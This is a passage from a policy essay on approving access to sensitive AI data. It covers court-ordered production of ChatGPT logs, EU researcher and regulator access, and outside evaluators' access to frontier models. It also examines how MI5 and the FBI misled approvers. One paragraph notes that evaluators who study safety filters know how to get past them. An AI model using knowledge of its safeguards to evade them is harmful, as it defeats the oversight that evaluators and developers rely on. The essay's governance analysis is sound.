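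Inspectors in many industries work without a judge's permission. This makes sense because they are examining a company's product and usually have no interest in any particular customer. Refusing them access could also leave a dangerous model untested. But training data can include users' conversations, and a user may not care much whether the official reading them is a detective or an inspector. Confidentiality duties limit what regulators can do with the material afterwards, but neither article gives those users a hearing before regulators get access.

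### The order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

In a lawsuit, lawyers represent the developer, so the approver hears both sides. The best-known example is the copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, which other news organisations and authors have since joined. The plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their work.

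The parties first disputed the size of the sample. OpenAI keeps old conversations in compressed form and said it would have to decompress billions of them to find every mention of the newspaper. In May 2025 the news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million. The plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million, then accepted 20 million. They chose the conversations from a list that did not include the conversations' text. In October they demanded the whole sample, but OpenAI maintained that it had agreed only to let them search it for relevant conversations.

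Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In its objection, OpenAI (2025) argued that the conversations belonged to people who had no role in the case and no chance to object. It said that removing names, contact details and account numbers would not make the conversations harmless, because a description of someone's immigration problems or finances is private even without a name. OpenAI also complained that Wang had protected the Times's ChatGPT logs from disclosure. The comparison is inexact because the newspaper had claimed a journalist's privilege for its logs, but it shows that a party to the case can defend its secrets much better than an absent user can.

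OpenAI proposed a narrower method, in which the two sides would search the sample for relevant terms and for runs of words that matched the plaintiffs' articles, and OpenAI would hand over only the matches. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant in this way, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. For the rest, automated classifiers could identify what people were using ChatGPT for without anyone reading the text.

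Wang found that the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, because they showed what else people did with ChatGPT. She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but thought that removing identifying details left little burden on users. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both of her orders on 5 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), Stein found that Wang had sufficiently weighed privacy against relevance. A district judge can overturn a magistrate's order of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein could uphold the orders without agreeing that producing everything was the best solution.

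The narrower method was good enough for counting copied passages. If a search finds 800 matches in 20 million conversations, the parties can calculate the rate without reading the rest. But the plaintiffs would have had less reason to trust the results, because word matching can miss a close paraphrase and they would have relied partly on their opponent's tools to find out what it had done. As a compromise, a neutral expert could have read a few thousand of the conversations that did not match to check what the search had missed.

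OpenAI complied, and its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a one-sided account by a party to the case, describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. That brought the total to 108 million. The additional conversations dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, so they were more likely to contain copies of it.

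In July 2026 the dispute turned to whether OpenAI had told the truth about its systems, and the news organisations asked the court to penalise the company. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegation that OpenAI had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work. They relied on recent testimony from an OpenAI employee. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In August OpenAI urged the judge to reject the penalties. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that one of them could stop the company from relying on the 20 million conversations itself.

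If the allegation is true, the negotiation over sampling started from a false account of what OpenAI could search. Even if it is false, the judges had to rely on the company for facts about its own systems, much as an internal approver relies on the engineer, although here the plaintiffs could question an employee under oath. By OpenAI's account, it in turn discovered that the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed their funding of a key study, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion. In a one-sided application, there might have been nobody to check for such problems.

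The users had no lawyer. OpenAI argued well for their privacy, but it also had its own reasons to keep evidence of copying from its opponents. A company that expected the logs to help its case might have handed them over without objecting. In a separate copyright case, Anthropic offered to produce an entire sample of five million exchanges. The court could have appointed someone with no stake in the outcome to represent only the users.

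The lawsuit also gave the plaintiffs access to training data, which they searched on machines OpenAI supplied. In 2024 the Times said that OpenAI had destroyed some of the newspaper's search work. OpenAI answered that a change the Times had requested to one machine had erased the folder structure on a temporary drive, but that no actual data was lost. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial.

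Less famous litigants can use this route too. Christakis warns that an opponent in a divorce or employment dispute could demand someone's chatbot conversations, and that no special privilege protects them. A US lawyer can usually send such a demand without asking a judge, who becomes involved only if somebody objects. In a policy published in April, OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in civil cases, where this is legally possible and appropriate. An objection therefore depends on the user reading the notice in time and being able to afford a lawyer.

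### Researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives academic researchers a legal route to company data, but it was designed for search engines and very large online platforms like social networks. "Vetted researchers" can use it to study the systemic risks of these services, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. The full procedure, which includes access to non-public data, has been open since October 2025.

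The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the platform is established, approves the researcher and sends the platform a reasoned request for data. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who is funding the work and be able to keep the data secure. The data must be necessary and proportionate for the project, and the researcher must publish the results free of charge. This is nearly full pre-authorisation, and researchers and platforms can both read the criteria in advance.

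The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data or that providing access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and it must suggest an alternative. The platform cannot object on the grounds of users' privacy, so it is up to the regulator to protect that privacy when examining the researcher's plan.

The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. That access is covered by a different part of Article 40 and doesn't need the regulator's approval. The fine shows that the Commission will punish a platform for shutting researchers out, but it offers little guidance on when a regulator should let them see private data.

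Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT has enough users but is hard to categorise, because it answers questions like a search engine and also lets people share customised versions, as a platform might. OpenAI cited the Act's general reporting duties for online services and platforms in a cover letter to its 2025 transparency report, but those duties give researchers no access to data. Researchers can probably get a chatbot's data more easily when it is part of a designated platform, as Grok is part of X. Even then, they would have to connect their project to a systemic risk and explain why they needed private conversations when so many of Grok's replies are public.

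### Outside evaluators and the developer's consent

Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, or whether its safeguards work. Some are private organisations, such as Apollo Research and METR, and others are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Their access depends mostly on the developer's agreement, although a thorough evaluation is usually riskier for the developer than a shallow one.

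Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators often get only black-box access, meaning they can question the model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. An evaluator with too little time or access may miss a dangerous ability, and the public may then take the lack of a finding as evidence that the model is safe.

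The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and might suit a small update. The middle level adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information about it. At the highest level, evaluators can inspect the whole model, retrain it for testing and receive comprehensive information, which can include details of the training data. This level might suit a model far more capable than the last one. The levels would make it easier to see when a company had given too little access for the situation, but they wouldn't oblige it to give more.

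Developers have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses, and one who has studied the safety filters knows how to get past them. Evaluators also work for several rival companies and could carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can probably deal with these risks, such as accounts that expire automatically, records of every file opened, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not take them away.

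*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) takes a more systematic approach. The report, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. It rates the severity of seven kinds of risk for each of six kinds of access, including access to training data and to a model's internals. The risks include model theft, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after the job is over. The ratings help the parties choose technical, procedural or contractual controls, but they are indicative judgements by the experts and are not based on incident counts. Google supported the project and staff from AI developers took part in the workshops, so both the people who wanted access and those who controlled it influenced the result.

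Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for the controls to developers, evaluators or both. That makes sense for security, but it leaves open who should decide when the two disagree about how much access is enough. A developer could agree in advance to let an outside body decide. That body would need to hear both sides' reasons, and it would spend much of its time reviewing refusals, whereas an internal approver mostly worries about granting too much access.

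### The routes compared

The table covers ordinary requests, not emergencies.

| Applicant | Approver | Test | Who gets a hearing first | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US police seeking conversations** | A judge | Probable cause, and a clear description of what the police want | Only the police; the developer can object once it receives the warrant | The developer can ask the court to cancel the warrant; a defendant can challenge the evidence later |
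| **EU investigators seeking conversations from another member state** | A judge, court or investigating judge | Necessary and proportionate, for a sufficiently serious offence | Only the investigators; the developer and often a second authority can then object on limited grounds | The person concerned can go to court in the issuing country |
| **EU regulators under the AI Act** | The regulator itself | Needed to check compliance or, for the most capable models, to investigate systemic risk; stricter conditions for the source code of high-risk systems | Sometimes the developer; not the users | The developer can go to court afterwards |
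| **Litigants in a US civil case** | Often nobody until someone objects, then a judge | Relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs | Both parties; other users only if they receive notice | A higher judge, who usually defers to the first decision |
| **Vetted researchers in the EU** | The national Digital Services Coordinator | Independent research on systemic risks, with necessary data and adequate security | The researcher, then the platform on limited grounds; not the users | The platform can ask for changes; either side may be able to go to a national court |
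| **Outside evaluators** | Usually the developer | Whatever the two agree; "appropriate" access under the EU Code | The evaluator and the developer | Usually none, beyond what the contract provides |

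## How approvers have been misled

Nearly every approver described so far has to rely on facts that the applicant supplies. Courts and inspectors in Britain and the United States have recorded in detail how this can go wrong. Two of the three cases below involved applications for surveillance powers. The other concerned MI5's evidence to courts, and its answers to an inspectorate, about an informant known as Agent X. It did not involve a request for access, but the record shows in unusual detail how one false account got past several independent checks. These cases don't show how often this happens, because nobody can count the ones that never became public.

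### MI5's data stores

When MI5 wants to intercept someone's communications, it applies to the Home Secretary for a warrant. Since 2018 a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, has also had to approve the Home Secretary's decision. MI5 must destroy its copies of the material once it no longer has grounds to keep them. Under a 2016 code, agencies were to set time limits for keeping bulk material, normally no more than two years, and to automate deletion as far as possible.

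MI5 failed to follow these rules in a system that it used to store and analyse such material. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal found in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (Edis, Lieven and Flint, 2023) that MI5 had kept data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019. MI5 admitted that it had known since late 2015 that it might be breaking the rules on reviewing and deleting data, and since May 2016 that the risk was very high. It also accepted that it should have told the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the surveillance agencies, in 2016. The commissioner did not learn of the problem until 21 February 2019.

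Meanwhile, MI5 kept applying for warrants. Under official guidance from March 2018, an application should include an assurance that the agency will handle the material lawfully and keep it no longer than necessary. Applicants should also make all reasonable efforts to mention information that weakens their case. MI5 left out information about its handling of data, so even if all its reasons for suspecting a particular person were true, the Home Secretary would still have been misinformed about what would happen to the data afterwards. Because applications repeat a standard assurance, a fault in a single system could undermine every approval that relied on that assurance.

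The tribunal found that MI5 had sought warrants without full disclosure, but it also criticised those who approved them. A minister must take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts before deciding. The Home Office had received enough warning that successive home secretaries should have asked questions, but they didn't. The tribunal itself may also have been misled. Liberty and Privacy International, the campaign groups that brought the case, alleged that MI5 had not disclosed the problem in an earlier case about its bulk data, which the tribunal first ruled on in October 2016.

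MI5 eventually reported the failures itself. The Home Secretary gave Parliament an outline in May 2019, and documents from another of Liberty's cases made the details public a month later. The tribunal's judgment came more than eight years after the unlawful retention began. MI5 had admitted to failures that occurred from 2016 onwards but disputed whether they started earlier or went beyond deletion.

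For part of this period, the 2018 code gave agencies ten working days to report a serious error to the commissioner, but the ten days began only when the agency's own internal process had established that there was one. Agencies were supposed to confirm suspected errors quickly, but the code set no time limit for doing so. An organisation can therefore postpone the deadline by delaying its investigation.

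### Agent X and the missing notes

The tribunal described candour as disclosing "the good, the bad and the ugly" in a claim brought by a woman known as Beth. Her former partner, X, was an MI5 informant. The BBC accused him of being a neo-Nazi who had attacked her with a machete, and Beth said he had used his work for MI5 to frighten her.

MI5's policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is an informant. In June 2020 Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist, planned to include X in a story. MI5's head of communications, known in court as Officer 2, phoned him and said that X worked for MI5, to persuade him to leave X out. Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain (2025), in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC*, count nine calls between De Simone and Officer 2, some lasting 40 minutes or more. Officer 2 also departed from the policy in relation to five other people.

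In January 2022 the Attorney General asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X. An MI5 deputy director, "Witness A", signed a statement that in the June 2020 conversations MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's role. He had not taken part in those conversations. His claim mattered because MI5 wanted to keep parts of the case secret from the BBC, and hiding a fact that MI5 had already told the BBC's reporter would have been much harder to justify.

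Special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers, represented the BBC's interests in the secret part of the case. They asked for notes of the conversations. The Attorney General's side replied that there were none, and that MI5 must have kept to its policy because it would have recorded any departure from it. Carr and colleagues point out that the lack of notes actually gave MI5 less reason to be sure it had kept to the policy.

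The special advocates then sent 11 precise questions, including how Witness A could know what had been said and how confident he was. The answers arrived five days before the main hearing. One answer was that MI5 had no policy of making notes of all calls with journalists. In fact, its media policy required staff to write up every contact. Officer 2 later told investigators that he had "almost certainly" made notes at the time but no longer had them.

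De Simone could have contradicted all this, but the questions and answers were secret, and nobody showed him any of them until March 2025. He had told the court in February 2022 that Witness A's account differed from his own recollection "in various respects", without saying which. The Attorney General's side then relied on the fact that the BBC had not alleged a departure from the policy. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who had advised police applicants to put on a "defence hat", agreed to secret hearings partly because of the false evidence.

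### One source behind four checks

In August 2022, inspectors from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) examined MI5's file on X. They correctly concluded that MI5 had told the BBC about him, and said so in a draft report they sent to MI5 in February 2023. MI5 flatly denied it. According to IPCO (2025), the commissioner asked that December for any documents from the time that supported the denial, but MI5 had none. MI5 gave IPCO firm assurances and copies of the evidence it had given the High Court, and IPCO removed the finding from its final report in March 2024.

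IPCO explains that it did not need to know whether MI5 had disclosed X's role, because MI5 should have kept a clear record either way. The final report criticised MI5 for not having one. That is a fair defence of the inspection, but other people relied on the report. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which was hearing Beth's claim, had its own independent lawyer, Sarah Hannett, who saw some of the secret material. According to the tribunal, she thought she could not question IPCO's revised conclusion, and did not pursue the matter. In June 2024 the tribunal ruled for MI5 on the secrecy of X's role, relying partly on the High Court's earlier judgment.

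By then the special advocates, the High Court, IPCO and the tribunal had all considered the matter, and MI5's account still stood because IPCO had withdrawn its finding against MI5. These reviews were weaker confirmation than they seemed, because MI5's denials all relied on Officer 2's word. MI5 had persuaded IPCO with evidence from the High Court case, and IPCO's change of mind had then reassured the tribunal's lawyer. De Simone reports in *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* that IPCO's final report cited his witness statement as confirmation that MI5 had disclosed nothing, although he had not written that.

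Witness A also left important things out of his statement to the tribunal. He did not say that he had no direct knowledge of the conversations or that he had seen no written records of them, and he did not mention MI5's policies on when it could depart from "neither confirm nor deny". He mentioned IPCO's draft report but wrote only that MI5 had concerns about its methods and some of its conclusions. MI5's barrister later accepted that this passage fell short of the duty of candour.

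In November 2024 De Simone told MI5 that the BBC planned to report the truth. Government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by its entire account, and invited him to produce evidence. On 13 December MI5's legal team went to the BBC and listened to his recording of one of the calls. Five days later the lawyers wrote to Chamberlain that the evidence Witness A had signed almost three years earlier might be wrong.

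### The inquiries and the contempt ruling

MI5 began an internal investigation, and Sir Jonathan Jones, formerly the government's most senior legal official, carried out an external review. Both concluded that nobody had set out to mislead the court. In Jones's account, Officer 2 had taken no notes and misremembered the calls many months later. But neither MI5's investigators nor Jones had asked De Simone what was said on the calls or what other records he had, and Jones had not at first spoken to Officer 2. MI5 had asked Jones to establish what happened without making findings about why individuals had acted as they did. Carr and colleagues refused to rely on either inquiry and called for a new one.

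The poor-memory explanation had another weakness. BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy* describes a note of an internal meeting at which Officer 2 gave a detailed account of a conversation with De Simone, including the journalist's "long pauses". The officer insisted that he had kept to the policy.

Sir John Goldring, the deputy commissioner, led the new investigation. IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (2025) reported that his team sought and reviewed many documents that the courts had never received. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings. Officer 2 had known throughout what he had done and had not reported it, and others at MI5 also knew. The court had understood that MI5 authorised the disclosure, but Goldring found that nobody had obtained proper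 authorisation. MI5's lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to a witness statement understood the duty of candour, so they never explained it.

Goldring concluded that Officer 2's lies "formed the foundation of MI5's false account", according to LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings*. A summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), adds that a second senior officer helped to keep the false account going by misrepresenting what someone had told him. MI5 accepted the findings "without reservation", JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence* reports, but Officer 2's barrister told the High Court in September 2026 that his client denied acting dishonestly, had been under heavy pressure during the Covid restrictions and had not directly caused the false evidence to reach the courts.

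Beth's lawyers wanted the court to begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to two years in prison. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that proceedings against individual officers, MI5's director general or MI5 itself would not be in the public interest. Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026) notes that the police can still refer the matter to prosecutors if they think they have enough evidence of a crime.

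In *Spies and judges*, the legal commentator David Allen Green finds some of the court's reasons unconvincing, such as its concern that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism. He points out that courts fine water companies and charities, which could also put the money to better use. He has more sympathy with the judges' reason that they could not simply adopt Goldring's findings when the people concerned disputed them. But he doubts that prosecutors will see a public interest in acting after a court has found none. The known consequences for individuals are modest. MI5's barrister told the court that Officer 2 had lost his good reputation among colleagues and that MI5 had suspended another officer pending disciplinary proceedings. Lawless (2026) reports in *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* that the government has promised closer supervision of MI5.

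### The courts' guidance on second-hand statements

Witness A had signed a corporate witness statement, in which one person gives evidence on behalf of an organisation. Carr and colleagues did not ban these statements but set out how to write them. Where possible, the person with the most direct knowledge should give the evidence. If someone else does, that person should name each source, in secret if necessary, and give the date each was asked. The statement should record how confident the sources are and whether anyone has independently tested what they remember. Each source should also read the relevant passage and confirm that it is right.

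If Witness A had followed these rules, the court would have learned that there were no notes, that the claim depended on an officer's memory of calls 19 months earlier, and that nobody had tested it. Chamberlain would probably have wanted to hear from Officer 2. The rules can't stop a determined liar, but Officer 2 would have had to confirm the false sentence himself, and the court would have known whom to hold responsible. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the rules make more work for the people preparing evidence.

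### The surveillance of Carter Page

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether US agencies may spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country, and it usually hears only from the government. In October 2016 the FBI applied to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign and an energy consultant with contacts in Russia. Four different judges approved the first application and three renewals, and the surveillance lasted almost a year. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, reported at least 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals.

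One omission was Page's relationship with the CIA. The FBI used Page's past contacts with Russian intelligence officers as a reason to suspect him. But the CIA had told the FBI in August 2016 that it had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told it about some of his dealings with Russian officers. A Justice Department lawyer working on the application asked whether Page had been a source. An FBI agent replied that the relationship was old and outside the scope of the request, and the court was never told about the relationship.

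The question came up again before the last renewal, in June 2017. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, added words to a CIA email about Page's status, stating that Page was not a source. He then forwarded it to the supervisor who was going to swear to the application. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in 2020 to making a false statement and received probation. He admitted adding the words but said he had believed they were true.

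The applications also relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer whose research Trump's political opponents had paid for. The FBI told the court that Steele's earlier information had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who dealt with Steele told Horowitz that only some of it had been corroborated and that most of it had never been used in court. FBI rules required the agent to approve the description, but nobody obtained that approval, and the FBI repeated the claim in the renewals.

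In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, whose account conflicted with parts of Steele's reports. In its next two renewal applications, the FBI left out the conflict and described the source as "truthful and cooperative". A judge could easily have taken this as support for Steele's reports, even though they looked less reliable if the source was telling the truth.

The press revealed the surveillance in April 2017, and it became the subject of a national political dispute. The Justice Department told the court about some of the omissions in July 2018 but maintained that the applications were still sound. Horowitz's team had to go through more than a million documents and conduct over 170 interviews, an investigation on a scale that few targets of secret surveillance could expect. In January 2020, more than three years after the first application, the court disclosed that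 the department had conceded there was too little evidence to justify at least the last two orders.

### Why the false accounts arose

Two of the three cases involved deceit. Clinesmith admitted altering the email, and Goldring found that Officer 2 had lied. Both men were several steps from the approver, and the people who signed the statements to the courts may have believed them. An approver who assesses only the requester's honesty could miss this kind of deceit.

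Poor record-keeping made the lie about Agent X much easier to sustain. If notes of the calls had been on file, Witness A would have had better evidence than Officer 2's word, and MI5 would have struggled to persuade IPCO to abandon its finding. In the data case, MI5 had plenty of internal documents about the problem but withheld the information from the commissioner, which better records would not have prevented.

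In the Agent X and Carter Page cases, agencies repeated earlier claims without properly checking them, which is also an obvious danger with standard assurances like those in MI5's warrant applications. MI5 repeated Witness A's evidence to the tribunal, and the FBI carried its description of Steele from one application to the next. To prevent this, the FBI required agents to keep a file with a document supporting each factual claim and to recheck old claims before a renewal. Horowitz found that they had not done so properly. Even if they had, the procedure would not have revealed that a relevant fact was missing, because it tested only whether the statements in an application had support.

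People who believe in a case can also omit facts without thinking they are being dishonest. The FBI agents mostly told Horowitz that they couldn't remember why they had omitted something, that it might have been an oversight, or that they hadn't thought it relevant or important. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who prepared the applications, but he did not find their explanations satisfactory. The errors made the case against Page look stronger than it was. Honest slips should sometimes make a case look weaker, although an inspector looking for unfairness to a suspect is less likely to list those. In his 2023 report, John Durham, a special counsel who reviewed the investigation, attributed much of the problem to confirmation bias.

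Loyalty probably affected MI5 too. It continued to "neither confirm nor deny" X's role until May 2025, months after admitting that it had told the BBC about it. Carr and colleagues called that position patently unrealistic. By then MI5 was defending a general policy that protects informants' lives, and its officials may have found it hard to treat X as an exception.

An agency's own explanation deserves some caution, because an oversight is less embarrassing to admit than a lie. MI5 first explained the Agent X affair as a matter of memory and missing notes, and its internal investigators still believed Officer 2 after seeing De Simone's further evidence. Only Goldring, who investigated independently, concluded that Officer 2 had lied. The causes also combine, and Officer 2's account survived because he had left no record, colleagues who knew better did not correct it, and others repeated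 it in good faith.

### What would be different in an AI company

The engineer's request for 50,000 conversations could mislead an approver even if the engineer never deliberately lies. The engineer might copy a sentence from an earlier request promising that the company deletes all copies after 30 days. If the deletion program covers the main log store but not the separate system where engineers analyse samples, the promise is false in every request that contains it. This is close to what happened in MI5's data stores. An AI agent that drafts renewals from old requests would make such errors even easier to repeat.

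Second-hand statements would also be common. A team leader may file a request on behalf of several engineers, relying on a summary from a colleague who tried the privacy-preserving tool and thought it was useless. The courts' guidance applies here with little change. The team leader can name the colleague, date the test and attach the result, and the colleague can confirm the summary. This would take perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable for a request to access 50,000 private conversations but excessive for a request to see a chart of daily traffic.

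The biggest difference is that the approver may have the same employer as the applicant. The judges and IPCO's inspectors didn't work for MI5 and had legal powers to demand information, yet they still accepted its assurances. An internal approver would find it harder to refuse a senior manager who wanted the detector repaired by Friday. But an internal approver may be able to inspect the systems directly and question the engineer's colleagues, whereas secrecy rules stopped the special advocates from freely discussing MI5's answers with De Simone. IPCO's inspectors reached the right conclusion from the file, then wrongly changed it because they relied on MI5's assurances. An internal approver could guard against this mistake by refusing to drop a finding based on records unless the applicant produces better records.

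An AI company can also have far more complete records than MI5 had of those telephone calls. Its systems can automatically log every search, every conversation opened and every change to a detector, so the approver doesn't have to depend on anyone's memory. This would help most with poor record-keeping and repeated claims, and less with loyalty to a case. The FBI's own files contained much of what the court should have heard about Page, but the agents who chose what to pass on left it out. Logs protect against selective disclosure only if the approver, or someone working for the approver, can search them.

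MI5's mistake about the missing notes is easy to repeat with computer records. An engineer may point out that the logs show no export of conversations. This is good evidence if the system records every export and was working at the time, but photographing a screen leaves no entry. A log also would not normally show why the engineer opened a conversation, or what the team said in a meeting about gentler ways to repair the detector. An approver most needs to hear about those doubts and alternatives, but they may never be written down.

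De Simone could prove MI5 wrong because he had been on the phone call and had kept a recording. A chatbot user has no comparable record of what the company's staff read or why. If the engineer's request was misleading, the engineer's teammates would usually be best placed to know, but they may want the detector repaired just as much.

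## Choosing an independent approver

Choosing an approver is hard largely because knowledge and independence conflict. The engineer's teammates understand the broken detector best, but they are hardly neutral. A judge has no stake in the repair and probably has no experience with misuse detectors.

The main candidates are a colleague, a separate team inside the company, a committee of the board, an outside body and a judge. Five questions help to compare them: who appoints, pays and can dismiss the approver; whether the approver could refuse the chief executive; whether they understand the system; whether they can demand records; and how fast they decide.

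### The European tests

In *Prokuratuur* (C-746/18), the Estonian phone-records case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that prosecutors could not approve access themselves, because the same office directed the investigation and could later bring the case to trial. This was so even though Estonian law required them to act independently and to consider evidence in a suspect's favour as well as evidence against. An approver must be a third party in relation to the authority that wants the data, take no part in the investigation and be neutral towards both sides. It must also be free from external influence and have the powers it needs to weigh the investigation against people's privacy.

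The test is about the approver's position, so even a scrupulously fair person can fail it. The head of misuse detection, for example, would be deciding whether their own team's repair justifies reading users' conversations. A privacy officer whose bonus depends only on preventing leaks also fails, because they have a reason to refuse every request.

An approver can pass this test and still be useless. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights examined Russia's phone-tapping rules, which looked strict on paper. The police needed a court's permission and had to give reasons for their request. The judge could demand supporting material and had to give reasons for allowing the tap. The European Court said that an approver must be able to verify that there is a reasonable suspicion against the person concerned, including whether any facts support it.

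Russian judges had the power to scrutinise tapping requests but rarely used it. They rejected a request only if the wrong person had signed it, it did not mention the offence, or the law did not allow tapping for that offence. According to notes from three courts, judges had never asked the police for more material, even though one of the courts received requests with no supporting material. Russia's Constitutional Court had recommended that judges check the suspicion and the need for the tap, but the law did not clearly oblige ordinary courts to do so. The European court found a violation of the right to private life.

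An AI company could easily end up with the same kind of approver, one who checks that the engineer filled in every box and a manager signed the form but never asks to see the detector's error rates. Neither European ruling binds a company deciding on its own engineer's request. They are still a good standard, because an approver needs both independence and the means to check the applicant's claims, and a company can easily provide one without the other.

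### The UK double lock

British surveillance law uses two approvers with different strengths. For the most intrusive powers, such as intercepting someone's calls, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally requires the "double lock" used for MI5's warrants. A minister must first find the warrant necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. The minister knows what the security services are worried about and answers to Parliament. The commissioners are serving or former senior judges, and removing one before their three-year term ends normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament.

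A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the most senior commissioner, to decide. In urgent cases the minister can issue a warrant before a commissioner approves it. A commissioner then has until the end of the third working day to decide whether to approve the warrant, which lapses if the commissioner refuses.

The commissioners can refuse to approve a minister's decision and can demand documents from the agencies. They are less independent in their appointment and funding, since the Prime Minister appoints and can reappoint them, and the Home Office funds their work. People also disagree about how closely they must examine a minister's decision. The Act requires them to apply the principles of judicial review, under which a court usually asks whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, and may uphold one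 it would not have made itself. Critics feared that the commissioners would check only procedure. But the Act also requires them to take enough care to meet its privacy duties, which suggests a closer examination.

The same false statement can fool both approvers, and MI5 has misled several independent overseers. Each approver may also check less carefully because the other exists. "Calculating how much a check catches" works out how much a second approver adds.

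An AI company could adapt the double lock for its most dangerous requests. The executive responsible for a model would state in writing why a change to its training is worth the risk, and someone the executive can't dismiss would then approve or refuse the change. At least the executive could not later claim that the engineers had acted alone.

### Colleagues and separate teams

A colleague can decide in minutes and often has access to the same records as the applicant. But a colleague on the same project is not a third party, and may soon need the applicant's approval for a request of their own.

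A separate team, perhaps within the legal or security department, has no deadline for the detector, but it still depends on management for its budget and existence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. An approver in a separate team would have reason to worry that repeated refusals could threaten the team's future.

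OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example of an internal body that can only advise. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and chair and decides whether to reappoint members after their one-year terms. The same person makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without consulting the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster".

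The group does better on knowledge and records. It receives reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, and it can ask for further tests or an outside expert's opinion. OpenAI also promised to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so there would be a record if the chief executive ignored a warning. Employees can request a summary of the group's recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. This is a reasonable design for a group that advises on model releases, but a company that sent it the engineer's request would get expert advice and still lack independent approval.

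OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, refers readers to the same decision-making rules. It also lists "multi-party approval" among the protections for unreleased model weights but does not specify who the other party is, so the approver could be a security officer in another department or an immediate colleague of the requester.

### Board committees

Of the internal candidates, only a board committee can refuse the chief executive from a position of greater power, because the board can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI has had such a committee since 2024. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee model launches and could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its safety concerns. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon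 University.

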